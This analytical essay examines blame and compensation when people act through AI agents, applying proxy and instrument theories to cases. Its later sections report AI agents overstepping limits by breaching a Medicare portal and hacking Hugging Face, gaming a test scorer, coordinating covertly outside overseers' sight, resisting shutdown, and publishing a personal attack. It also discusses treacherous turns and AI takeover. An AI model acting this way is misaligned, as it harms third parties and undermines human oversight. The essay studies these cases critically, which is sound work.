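When an intermediary buys Ana the wrong ticket, the person who owes the airline money need not be the person to blame for the mistake. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez distinguishes blame responsibility, having to answer for a wrong, from task responsibility, having to make good the damage. A person can have one without the other even when nobody acts for anyone else. For example, a guest who faints and pulls a vase off a shelf deserves no blame, but she will probably offer to replace it.

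### Answering for an instrument

Someone who uses an instrument is directly responsible for what she does with it. Suppose Ana rents a drill to put up a shelf and drills through a water pipe. She may have chosen a drill too powerful for the wall, drilled without looking for pipes, or let a child hold the drill while she answered the door. In each case the flood is her fault, and none of the blame can fall on the drill. Only the people who made the drill or rented it to her might share the blame.

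She has two main excuses. She can say that the drill was defective, for example because the maker had fitted a weak spring and the depth stop slipped. If so, the maker is responsible for the flood. Or she can say that the drill was properly made and handled but failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. In that case the flood was an accident and nobody is to blame. Both excuses depend on what she did beforehand. If the depth stop had already slipped on Monday and she used the drill again on Tuesday, neither excuse would help her much.

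Köhler applies rules of this kind to AI systems, including a rule that users should not change a system in ways that make harm more likely. Ana would break this rule if she switched off a setting that made her AI agent ask before paying. A developer that shipped the agent with the setting already off would find it harder to blame her.

### Answering for a proxy

When someone acts through a proxy, the proxy can also be to blame. Garcia-Godinez holds that the principal and the proxy share the blame unless one of them has an excuse, because the act needed both the authorization and its execution. Each is to blame for the whole act, which he compares to a killing by a gang, where every member is to blame for the killing and not only for his own part. If an owner and her estate agent sell a house that both know has rotten beams, the buyer can blame each of them for the whole deception. If the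 owner hid the rot so well that a proper inspection would have missed it, the estate agent has an excuse but the owner does not.

Who owes compensation depends on who authored the act. When a proxy acts within its authority, the principal is the author and has to compensate third parties. For example, if a company instructs its spokesperson to announce that its products meet the legal requirements, the company must pay for any damage the announcement does. When a proxy acts beyond its authority, the proxy is the author and has to compensate the principal. Garcia-Godinez adds that the principal may still be liable for poor supervision. In one example, an IT company installs an AI system for a client and the system breaks data protection rules. The IT company owes the compensation, but the client may also be liable if it did not supervise the work.

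These rules can leave outsiders badly off. Garcia-Godinez describes a company that authorizes its spokesperson to talk about a new product and later forbids her to reveal the price. She does not hear of the change and reveals the price. He says the company may argue it is not liable, because she acted outside her amended authority. If that argument succeeded, a shop that had printed the price in its catalogue would have a claim, at best, against a spokesperson who did nothing wrong. The legal rule of apparent authority would protect the shop, which had no way of knowing about the change. So whether a proxy acted within their authority can settle what the proxy and the principal owe each other, but what they owe an outsider also depends on what the outsider could see.

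### Dogs and employees

A dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites a postman, as may an employer when a careless employee injures a customer. Lawyers call this vicarious responsibility, which means answering for what another did because of one's relation to them. According to Garcia-Godinez, someone vicariously responsible owns an act's consequences, whereas someone responsible by proxy is its author. The dog's owner did not bite the postman through the dog, because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything. The employee has agreed to work for pay, and her conduct is entirely her own, though her employer takes the profits and bears the losses.

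Vicarious responsibility also differs from responsibility for an instrument. The law often makes a dog's owner pay for harm the dog does even if she was careful, whereas someone who used a drill with proper care has an excuse. A shepherd who sets her dog on a trespasser uses it as an instrument, but if the same dog slips its lead and bites the postman, she is responsible only as its owner.

Garcia-Godinez goes too far when he says that the relation between employer and employee is not based on authorization. A shop assistant sells coats in the shop's name and with its authority, so by his own definition she is a proxy when she works at the till. If she then mops the floor and leaves it wet, and a customer slips, the shop has not wetted the floor by proxy, but it may still have to pay damages. It is therefore better to classify acts than people. The same goes for AI agents. Ana's agent might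 order her a ticket and later crash a restaurant's booking page by sending it thousands of requests. Even if ordering the ticket was a proxy's act, crashing the page was not, because the page would have crashed whether or not anyone accepted the requests as Ana's.

### Four excuses

People who have acted through an intermediary, and sometimes the intermediaries, tend to offer one of a few excuses. Who can use each excuse depends on whether the intermediary was an instrument or a proxy agent.

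| Excuse | If the intermediary is an instrument | If the intermediary is a proxy | What the excuse leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It malfunctioned" | The user can say this if she chose, used and supervised it with care | Nobody can; a proxy may have been ill or confused, but that is his own excuse | A claim against the maker if there was a defect, otherwise an accident |
| "I did not know" | The user can say this if she could not reasonably have found out | The principal and the proxy can each say it about what they could not reasonably have known | Blame for anyone who did know, and often a bill for someone who didn't |
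| "It exceeded its authority" | Nobody can, because a tool has no authority to exceed | The principal can, if the limit was clear and she supervised the proxy properly | A proxy who owes compensation |
| "I was following instructions" | The user can, if she followed the maker's instructions | The proxy can, for acts within his authority | A maker or principal who has to pay, and a proxy who shares the blame if he knew that the act was wrong |

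Ignorance usually removes blame but not the duty to compensate. Garcia-Godinez uses "excuse" only for what reduces blame, and "exception" for what blocks a duty to compensate. If a company had good reason to think its toys were safe and announced that they were, it has an excuse when a toy hurts a child, but that excuse does not free it from paying the hospital bill.

Unlike "it malfunctioned," the excuse "it exceeded its authority" implies that someone else decided to go too far. The excuse therefore appeals to companies whose software has made an error, as Air Canada's chatbot had.

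An AI agent may write in its log that it was following instructions. This can be useful evidence, for instance if the instructions came from a web page that a stranger had tampered with. But the log entry is not an excuse in the way Ben's would be. When Ben says he did what Ana told him to do, he is asking her to stop blaming him, and he may be annoyed if she doesn't.

### A $900 ticket

Suppose Ana sets a $400 limit for a flight to Oslo and ends up with a non-refundable $900 ticket, so someone has to bear the extra $500.

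Ana might have set a $400 limit on an airline's website using a price filter that didn't work. If the last page clearly showed $900 and she clicked "Pay" without reading it, she accepted the price and bears the loss, even though the filter failed. If the last page showed $390 and the site charged her $900, she never agreed to the higher price and the airline should return $510. Either way, only Ana and the airline are involved, and responsibility depends on which of them made the mistake.

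If Ana had told Ben to stop at $400 and he still bought the $900 ticket, the airline could keep the money, because it knew nothing of the limit and Ana had sent Ben to buy. But Ana can object that Ben exceeded his authority, and unless he has a defense, he owes her the $500 above her limit. If she was willing to fly only at $400 or less and has no use for the seat, she might reasonably ask him for the full $900.

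Ben may well have a defense. The line may have been bad, and when he asked "nine hundred?" she said yes. Or he may have overspent on her last two trips and she paid without complaint, so he thought her limits were flexible. In such cases some or all of the loss goes back to her. Her excuse moves the burden to someone who can dispute it, pay it or return part of it. Ben has a bank account and other customers to worry about, and he may be insured. Garcia-Godinez notes that an insurer can take over a duty to compensate, but not the blame.

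Now suppose Ana typed the same limit into a request to her AI agent. The log shows that a $380 fare sold out during the search and the agent then put her Friday deadline ahead of the price. The airline again keeps the $900. Ana says the agent exceeded its authority, and she is right if it is a thin proxy, which adjusts what it does to what she has authorized. But the agent can't pay her, so she needs a claim against a person or a company.

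The travel company that supplied the program is the obvious candidate to bear the loss. A line of code in front of the payment system can refuse any charge above $400, even if the model doesn't understand budgets. If the company advertised a spending limit and left out this check, its product was defective and it should pay the $500. If it offered Ana a payment card with a $400 cap and warned her that the program might treat a limit in the request as a preference, but she declined the card, the loss seems to be hers. If a fraudster planted an instruction on a web page to make the program buy the more expensive ticket, the fraudster owes the money but will be hard to find. Ana and the company will probably argue over which of them should have guarded against the fraud.

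The program may also have failed even though the company tested it properly and Ana used it sensibly. The failure would then be an accident, but Ana would still bear the $500 loss because she has already paid the airline.

All these answers use the rules for instruments. Calling the AI agent a proxy adds only a debtor who cannot pay. Someone who finds the last outcome unfair might say that the travel company should stand behind its program as an employer stands behind an employee, and owe Ana the $500 whether or not anyone finds a defect. There is a good case for this, because if one booking in a thousand goes wrong by $500, the company can cover the cost by adding 50 cents to the price of each booking, while Ana would have to bear a large loss alone. But this would be vicarious responsibility, based on the company's relation to the program and the money the company makes from it, not on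 anything Ana authorized.

### The responsibility gap

An overpriced ticket that nobody has to answer for is a small example of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that they cannot foresee what a learning machine will do and do not control it well enough to be responsible for it. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made an argument about the commanders of autonomous weapons. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, there might be nobody to put on trial.

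Köhler sets out the reasoning behind these worries, though he rejects the conclusion. On this reasoning, the machine cannot be responsible because it is not a moral agent. A person can be responsible for an outcome only if she could control and foresee it. When a machine acts on its own, its agency comes between people and the outcome, and they lose that control and foresight. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be.

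The claim about foresight is the easiest to attack, since people can be responsible for risks they knowingly take, as Nyholm and Köhler both point out. Ana could not have foreseen that her AI agent would buy that particular seat for $900, but she could have foreseen that a program with her card details might overspend. What people can foresee also changes over time. A failure that nobody had imagined in 2004 may be familiar to anyone who has used an AI agent for a month, so a gap that was real at one time may later close. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies this idea in proposing strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, so that they could no longer avoid liability by saying they had not intended the harm.

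Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, look for control at an earlier stage. They think that describing systems as "going rogue" oversimplifies the problem, since the risks come mainly from people giving capable systems consequential permissions. On their view, people and organizations remain responsible for the goals they give a system, the access they allow it and the decision to deploy it, all of which they control. They also describe the user as a principal and the software as an actor with delegated authority. So they treat the software as a proxy but assign responsibility by something like the rules for instruments, which is consistent as long as the software is at most a thin proxy.

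This reply works less well when many people have each contributed a little, which was de Jong's worry about software. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. The $900 ticket might be due to a combination of Ana's wording, the travel company's instructions to the program, the model's training and a misleading page on the airline's site. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that when an action passes through a chain of agents, platforms and tools, it may remain technically traceable while nobody is accountable for it.

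Garcia-Godinez's distinction between blame and compensation helps show how serious the gap is. A legislature can close a gap in compensation by declaring who has to pay, as it does with dogs. It cannot assign blame this way, because a person who pays under a strict rule may have done nothing wrong. This hardly matters for an overpriced ticket, since Ana will be content with the $500. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also mentions an AI agent that wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. If a human colleague had done this, the programmer could have wanted him to admit his spite and apologize. Whoever set the AI agent running can apologize for that, but not for spite he never felt. Whether anything is missing here depends on whether the program had a motive. If it had none, the programmer is more like someone hit by a falling branch, who may want compensation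 but has nobody to resent.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records. The company noticed the incident in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address.

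On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), called the breaches accidental. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that AI agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* quotes a different explanation from the company, that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

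Kwon's words suit an instrument that went wrong in use. If the AI agent was an instrument, OpenAI was both its maker and its user, so it could not pass on responsibility by blaming a defect. It could only say that nobody could have foreseen the fault. This excuse has some merit, since a request for public statistics does not sound dangerous, and OpenAI's larger incident, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the technology company Hugging Face, came to light only in July. But OpenAI had chosen to run the model without the usual safeguards. Developers had also had some warning. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that an Alibaba AI agent had hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency.

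The AI agent was not acting as OpenAI's proxy, either within its authority or beyond it, although OpenAI's statement about authorization makes it sound like a proxy that went too far. The agent was not doing anything in OpenAI's name, and a file opens whether or not anyone regards the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI also could not have given the authorization that the agent lacked. Only the Australian government could allow someone to read those files, and on Garcia-Godinez's account nobody can hand over a power they do not have. So when OpenAI says that it had not authorized the model's actions, it can only mean that it did not want them, which is again the excuse of the user of a faulty tool.

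Comparing the AI agent to an employee does not help OpenAI either. If an OpenAI researcher had broken into the portal while looking up the statistics for his job, Australia could have asked the company to take responsibility for the break-in, even if his manager had not told him to do it.

None of these excuses covers the delay, because nobody acted through the AI agent when they waited, whether it was an instrument or a proxy. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and people at the company did not tell the government for the next four weeks. Kwon said that they had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff had seen it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. These were people's reasons for their own decision,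 and he did not claim that they were good enough.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that these include considering mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the developer or user did not intend, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would avoid the choice between models. A company would be guilty because it had neglected reasonable precautions, whether or not its AI agent's act counted as its own. This is close to how Köhler judges the owner of a police dog. Convictions would still not be easy because, as Edison points out, prosecutors would have to show more than that harm occurred, for example that the company had ignored warning signs. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties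 on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties, and that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection in future.

### When an AI agent hires people

The Medicare agent dealt only with computers, but an AI agent can also pay people to do things, as Ana's did when it sent a courier for her passport. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people. In February 2026, one agent posted a job for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam, so it is poor evidence of how common such hiring is, but it shows that a program can offer people work.

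In the paper's example, a user wants to commit a terrorist attack and has an AI agent split the preparations into jobs that look harmless, such as buying a backpack or renting storage space. Workers who take these jobs in good faith are innocent agents, like the nurse whom the doctor deceives about the syringe. The user is responsible for the attack whether the AI agent is an instrument or a proxy, because he intended the result and nobody else in the chain made a free and informed choice to bring it about. A worker who guesses the plan and chooses not to ask has a weaker excuse, since a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

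A criminal user may say that the AI agent did more than he wanted. According to the paper, he generally remains liable for a larger crime of the kind he had in mind, but not for an unrelated one that he neither intended nor foresaw. This resembles the rule about acting beyond authority, but it cannot be the same rule, because he had no authority to commit crimes and so could not give it to a proxy. His responsibility depends instead on what he intended and foresaw, like that of a man who sets fire to a shed and also burns down the house next to it.

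In the paper's harder case, the user has no criminal intent. Someone tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. It hires people to register a company and organize meetings. Weeks later, the user returns and is shocked by what the agent has done. The paper finds that neither the user nor the developer is liable, because neither intended a crime. The workers are liable only if they knew about the scheme, so if they didn't, nobody is liable.

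This analysis covers only intention. The rules for instruments also cover how a person used and supervised the instrument. This user gave a program an open-ended goal and a means of payment, then ignored it for weeks. That is at least careless and perhaps reckless, and the paper itself argues that users should be liable for recklessness. The proxy model widens the gap by letting the user say that her AI agent exceeded its authority, which shifts the blame to something that cannot bear it.

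The man who rented a hall for the meetings can say that he was following instructions. If a human organizer had instructed him, the police could ask the organizer to explain. Here the instructions came from an AI agent, and its user says that it exceeded its authority. Each excuse may be sincere, but together they leave the investors with nobody to blame. The investors still have a claim to their money. If it is in the user's account, she has no right to keep it, however good her excuse. The owner of the hall can also ask her for the rent if the AI agent booked it in her name and with her card, because he had reason to think that she was the customer.

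To close the gap, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge, offences for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and strict liability for developers in cases of public harm. It rejects making AI agents themselves criminally responsible as impractical. Strict liability makes more sense for users than for workers. The man with the Pepsi knows less than anyone else in the chain and probably earns the least. To be careful, he would have to ask the AI agent what the job was for, and he could not check its answer.

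The worker would be better off if he could ask a person. Komaitis and Chowdhury want every action of an AI agent to be clearly traceable to the human or organization that authorized it. If job offers from AI agents had to name that person, the worker could call her before he started, and she would learn what her program was doing in time to stop it.

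## How many agents and how many actions

A rule that makes every act of an AI agent traceable to a person assumes that someone can tell the acts apart and say who performed each one. That can be difficult even when the only intermediary is human. Suppose Ana inherits a house in Évora and, on Monday, gives a lawyer, Rui, power of attorney to sell it. On Thursday, while she is at work in Lisbon, he signs the deed at a notary's office, transferring the house to the buyer. Everyone agrees that Ana has sold her house, but philosophers disagree about how many actions this took and who performed them.

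### Counting a house sale

On the simplest view there was one action, and it was Ana's. This fits Hobbes's view that the author owns what the actor does. But it is hard to say which event her action was. If it was her signing the power of attorney on Monday, which the accordion effect lets us redescribe as selling the house, then Rui's signature was only one of its effects, like the light that comes on when someone flips a switch. Yet Rui knew what he was signing and could have refused. If her action was Rui's signing on Thursday, then she acted with his hand, which contradicts Davidson's claim that all anyone ever does is move their own body. The simplest view is right that Ana has to hand over the keys, but it doesn't count what Rui did as an action of his own.

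A second view, from Copp's *Collective actions and secondary actions* (1979), counts two actions, one by Rui and one by Ana. Copp calls an action secondary if we attribute it to someone on the basis of what another person did. As *Proxy Responsibility* presents his view, the other person's action constitutes the secondary one, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. The clay and the statue are in the same place, but they differ, because squashing the clay would destroy only the statue. In the same way, Rui's signing constitutes Ana's selling. He could have made the same marks without authority, and then there would have been a signing but no sale.

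Garcia-Godinez objects that Rui's signing constitutes only part of what Ana did, which he calls the execution. The action we attribute to Ana also includes her authorization, which Copp leaves out.

Copp could reply that the authorization is a condition of the sale, not part of it. A priest can marry a couple only because a bishop once ordained him, but the ordination is not part of the wedding. Timing seems to support this reply. Suppose Ana had given Rui a general power over all her property in 2019 and inherited the house in 2026. If the authorization were part of the sale, she would have begun selling the house seven years before she owned it.

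Garcia-Godinez can accept that. He treats the sale as a mereological sum, a whole made up of its parts, and those parts can be far apart in time, just as moves in a game of chess by post can be months apart. He also has an answer about the priest. The ordination came from the bishop, not the couple, whereas the authorization came from Ana and is all she contributed. If it isn't part of the sale, "Ana sold her house" doesn't report anything that Ana did. Copp could answer that this is what makes her action secondary. The question is then whether someone can do a thing entirely in virtue of what another person does. It is hard to find a case that settles this. A child whose guardian sells her house has not sold it, but both sides can explain why, since the child gave no authorization, whether authorization is a part of the sale or a condition for it.

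Garcia-Godinez counts one action made of two events, the authorization and the execution, each with its own agent. When the principal is a company, the authorization may itself be made of smaller events, such as the votes of its directors. Ana and Rui are the only two agents in the sale. They do not form a group agent, as a couple dancing a tango does on his account, because the sale does not make either of them a member of anything.

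The two events are not enough, however. Ana's brother sold her car after forgetting that she had once authorized him to. Both an authorization and a signature had occurred, but she had not sold the car through him. Garcia-Godinez can exclude this case because he requires the proxy to act on the power he received. On his account, the one action is therefore two events that stand in the right relation to each other. Calling the sale one action does not rule out other actions. Ana instructed a lawyer and Rui signed a deed, and anyone who counts those separately will get three actions, only one of which is a sale.

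### Who sold and who signed

Some of this disagreement comes from using the same verb for a part and the whole. Ludwig compares the proxy to someone who makes a move in chess. The move is part of the game, but nobody confuses the two because English has a word for each. Confusion is easy when one verb covers both the part and the whole, as "book" does for Ben and Ana. Similarly, a company announces layoffs when its spokesperson announces them, which sounds like two announcements or like one announcement with two agents. For Ludwig, the spokesperson is the direct agent of uttering the words, but not of the group's announcement.

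In the house sale, each person's part has its own verb. Ana sold the house and Rui signed the deed. If Ana instead signs the deed herself on her laptop with an electronic signature, one program encrypts the file, another stamps it with the time, and a third forwards it to the land registry, but Ana is the one who both sold and signed. The same would be true if forty programs had handled the file, or if she had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a real pen. Davidson would say that she performed one action with many descriptions, while Danto would count several acts, all of them hers.

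| How Ana sells the house | Actions in the sale | Agents | Who sold it? | Who signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through Rui, on the view that only the principal acts | One | One | Ana | Ana, by Rui's hand |
| Through Rui, according to Copp | Two, one constituting the other | Two | Ana | Rui |
| Through Rui, according to Garcia-Godinez | One, made of two events | Two | Ana, through Rui | Rui |
| With signing software | One (several for Danto) | One | Ana | Ana |

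The last row fits a little less neatly when the instrument is also a minimal agent, as Köhler thinks AI agents are. If such a program drafts the deed and applies Ana's signature, a second agent is involved, as when a sheepdog brings down the flock. But Ana is still the only seller, because we can explain why the sale is hers without mentioning the program.

### A slow internet connection

Rui is easy to count because he has one body and one name, but AI agents are harder to count because they can copy themselves, hand work to other programs, and disappear when it is finished. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. An AI app on a woman's phone offers to speed up her home internet, and she taps "Yes". The agent, a version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult a service built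 on another company's model, GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen models looks at the router and nearby connections, and the household's Alexa coordinates. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports a possible improvement of 60 percent and offers the technical details, which she declines.

Three months later two FBI agents knock at the door. Her home has been using the neighbours' networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor, which may be a federal crime. She asks Claude to investigate. The Qwens had consulted a crowd-sourced mapping service, and something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude had approved one of the routes. The Qwens no longer exist. Every other program says it stayed within her instructions, and none recognizes the build.

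The story contains at least four kinds of AI, but it is unclear how many agents they make up. The eighteen Claudes might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Another company made the GPT modules, but they worked so closely with the Claudes that they might belong to the same agent. The Qwens might only be parts of another agent, like limbs.

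Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. "Thin" identity, which is unrelated to the thin proxy described earlier, ties each thing an AI does to a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Suppose a malicious stranger had started one of the programs and it had misled an innocent Claude, or that nobody meant any harm and a program had treated the neighbours' networks as open to all. In either case, nobody can ask whether a person was malicious or careless until they know whose program it was. Finding out will often be hard, because even careful people have a reason to prefer that their programs leave no trail. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

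"Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by sorting programs into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals. The purpose is to let the law give each unit its own duties and penalties.

### Why separate the AI agents at all?

An employer can be hard to find, bankrupt or dead, and so can the user of an AI agent. But Arbel and colleagues think the main reason for thick identity would remain even if every user were alive, solvent and easy to find. They imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way to know what he was planning, and it cannot watch everyone all the time. The employee knew his plans and could have chosen not to carry them out.

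Arbel and colleagues think that AI agents are in a similar position, since their goals come from their training, the company's standing instructions, the user's request and what they find along the way. No human fully controls or even sees this mixture. Someone who asks an AI agent to organize a poetry reading hasn't decided on a venue or a guest list, and Arbel and colleagues say the simplest description is that the AI decided. They also argue that anything that pursues goals and adapts to obstacles will adapt to a fine.

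A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine Betty, whose identical twin gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, she has no reason to behave. In a second version, each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. The sister will then confess and go to prison so that Betty can carry on, and the law has to punish both of them. Both versions involve two bodies, but the first has two agents to deter and the second has, in effect, one.

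Engineers have the same difficulty when they try to stop a model from resisting shutdown. If all the running copies of a model are one agent with a single set of goals, that agent loses almost nothing when one conversation ends. If each conversation is an agent with its own task, that agent might resist being ended. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, the learned numbers that make up a model, partly because models have tried to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will work only if the weights are the right unit.

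### The A-corp

Their solution to both problems is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by humans but run by AIs. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could give limited permissions to other programs.

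This provides thin identity at once, because the certificate can be traced to an A-corp and the A-corp to its registered owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. An AI manager therefore has reason to share control only with programs that have the same goals, and to keep checking on them. A-corps that do this badly will waste their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and to take precautions because paying damages would reduce the resources they need.

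One of the three main objections Arbel and colleagues consider is that their proposal anthropomorphizes software. They reply that they make no claim about consciousness or moral standing, only that we can predict and influence such systems best by treating them as decision-makers. They mention bacteria that swim towards nutrients to show how little responding to incentives requires. The comparison is fair, but since nobody could appoint a bacterium as a proxy, showing that a system responds to incentives does not show that it can be a proxy.

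Another objection concerns what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. The incentives in an A-corp seem to offer little protection against this, because a penalty deters only a system that expects to suffer it. The third objection is that A-corps could grow into an AI oligarchy, or could gradually take decisions out of human hands. This is awkward because the scheme relies on the threat of losing property, so an A-corp has to own enough to have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues hold that an AI's need for resources, which others see mainly as a danger, also gives people a way to influence it.

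The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has proposed a ban on businesses run by algorithms. He expects them to be useful mostly for crime and to settle wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could impose their own rules at a few points that no such business can avoid, such as access to American markets and to computing power.

The certificate also suits some acts much better than others. People can refuse to sign a contract with a program that has no certificate, or to lend it money. But the programs in the story could have used a neighbour's network without showing a certificate to anybody, so the certificate would not have helped the FBI. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the programs ran on somebody's computing power and that the bill would lead to an A-corp. That would help if every provider of computing power kept such records, but then the records, not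 the certificate, would identify the A-corp.

Ana's position would also change if she owned an A-corp. If its AI manager booked her a flight, the manager would be acting in the A-corp's name. She would be a shareholder whose company had bought her a ticket, which is closer to owning Ben's travel agency than to employing Ben.

### What each model has to count

Someone who regards AI agents as instruments needs only a thin notion of identity for them. If the woman in the story used the programs as tools, it makes no difference whether she used one Claude or eighteen. It matters who started each program and for what result. An engineer may still want to know which program failed, but nobody needs to know that to say who acted.

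On the proxy model the number of agents matters, because authority belongs to a particular agent. Suppose Ana tells her AI agent to spend no more than €300, and it starts a copy of itself to search a second website. She then lowers the limit to €250, but only the first program receives the message. The copy buys a ticket for €280. If the two programs are one proxy, that proxy knew the new limit and exceeded its authority. If they are two proxies, the copy kept to the only limit it had, and the first program was at fault for not passing the message on. This question hardly arises when the proxies are human, because Ben and his colleague are obviously different people.

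A proxy model may need a different form of thick identity from the one Arbel and colleagues propose. They separate AI agents by their goals, because they want penalties to work. A proxy model has to separate them by what each has been authorized to do, which may produce different units. Two partners in Rui's firm may share the single goal of selling Ana's house, but only Rui can sign, because only he has the power of attorney. A single program with stable goals could also work for both Ana and the man who is buying from her. Both ways of separating agents require much more than tracing an act to a human being.

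### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

How to count AI agents became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not approved and, over several days, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them eventually took part in the attack.

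The agents did not set out to attack Hugging Face. Some of the test problems were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept false solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that they gave each other jobs to find out more about the scoring, and that the attack grew out of that research.

Thin identity doesn't prevent us from tracing the break-in to OpenAI, which built the agents, started them and owned the computers. But this doesn't show that the break-in was a single action by OpenAI. OpenAI was using its agents to measure what they could do, and it didn't use them to break into Hugging Face, just as Davidson's officer didn't use his torpedo to sink the *Bismarck*. The officer still sank the ship unintentionally, and OpenAI might likewise have broken in unintentionally, unless the agents' own choices were free and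 informed enough to make the break-in their action instead. The agents weren't OpenAI's proxies either, because the break-in was executed without being authorized, whereas the house sale was authorized on Monday and executed on Thursday. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, adds that many agents wrote that the attack lay outside the scope of the test and, with few exceptions, joined in anyway. A proxy who wrote that would be admitting that it had exceeded its authority, but these agents had no authority to exceed.

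The second possibility is that there were 700 actions, but this number is uncertain. An unsigned explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, gives it as a count of transcripts, each of which records a single run of a model. There are data on 1,206 runs, and roughly 700 transcripts contain signs of participation in the attack. Newsbeast puts the figure at 688 and reports that OpenAI first announced that two of its models had escaped. So there were two AI agents if one counts models and 688 if one counts runs. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the transcripts because there were far too many to read by hand. Mother Jones quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

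Even if each run was an agent, there were not 700 break-ins. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together towards goals that none could have reached alone. They were like the people in Ludwig's example who together form a ring around a house.

That suggests a third answer, that a group broke in. The evidence for this is stronger than in Nyholm's case of a car and its passenger. According to Shivam, the agents split large problems into smaller tasks and shared what they had found. One became a coordinator and, by METR's estimate, handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Some agents wrote of sacrificing themselves for the "swarm". Mother Jones describes a transcript in which an agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay,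 and was then apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

It is harder to say what kind of group it was. Garcia-Godinez understands a group agent as a structured whole whose members have roles and act according to them. The message board had something like roles, but the coordinator held no formal position that it could lose, and during its active periods it made only about 10 percent of the assignments. In a sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that came from the coordinator, directly or through others. Some 500 agents on the board apparently took no part in the attack, and at least twenty transcripts show an agent asking itself whether it should join in this or other cheating. The group looks more like a crowd in which some people start giving directions than like a company. On Ludwig's account, even a well-organized group is not an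 additional agent, so the break-in would be the sum of what its members did.

The agents that took assignments were not the coordinator's proxies either, for the same reasons that the Medicare agent was not OpenAI's proxy. The nearest parallel is the case of Contender and Goon, where Contender decides and Goon carries out the decision.

If we count agents by their goals, as Arbel and colleagues propose, the talk of sacrifice suggests that some of these agents resembled the second pair of twins. If so, switching off one of them would not have deterred the rest, and a penalty would have had to reach all of them at once. The agent that tried to delay fits this description less well, and what an agent writes in a transcript may be poor evidence of its goals. The incident supports the claim that AI agents respond to incentives, but it doesn't support adding more incentives, since these agents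 went to Hugging Face because of a test score.
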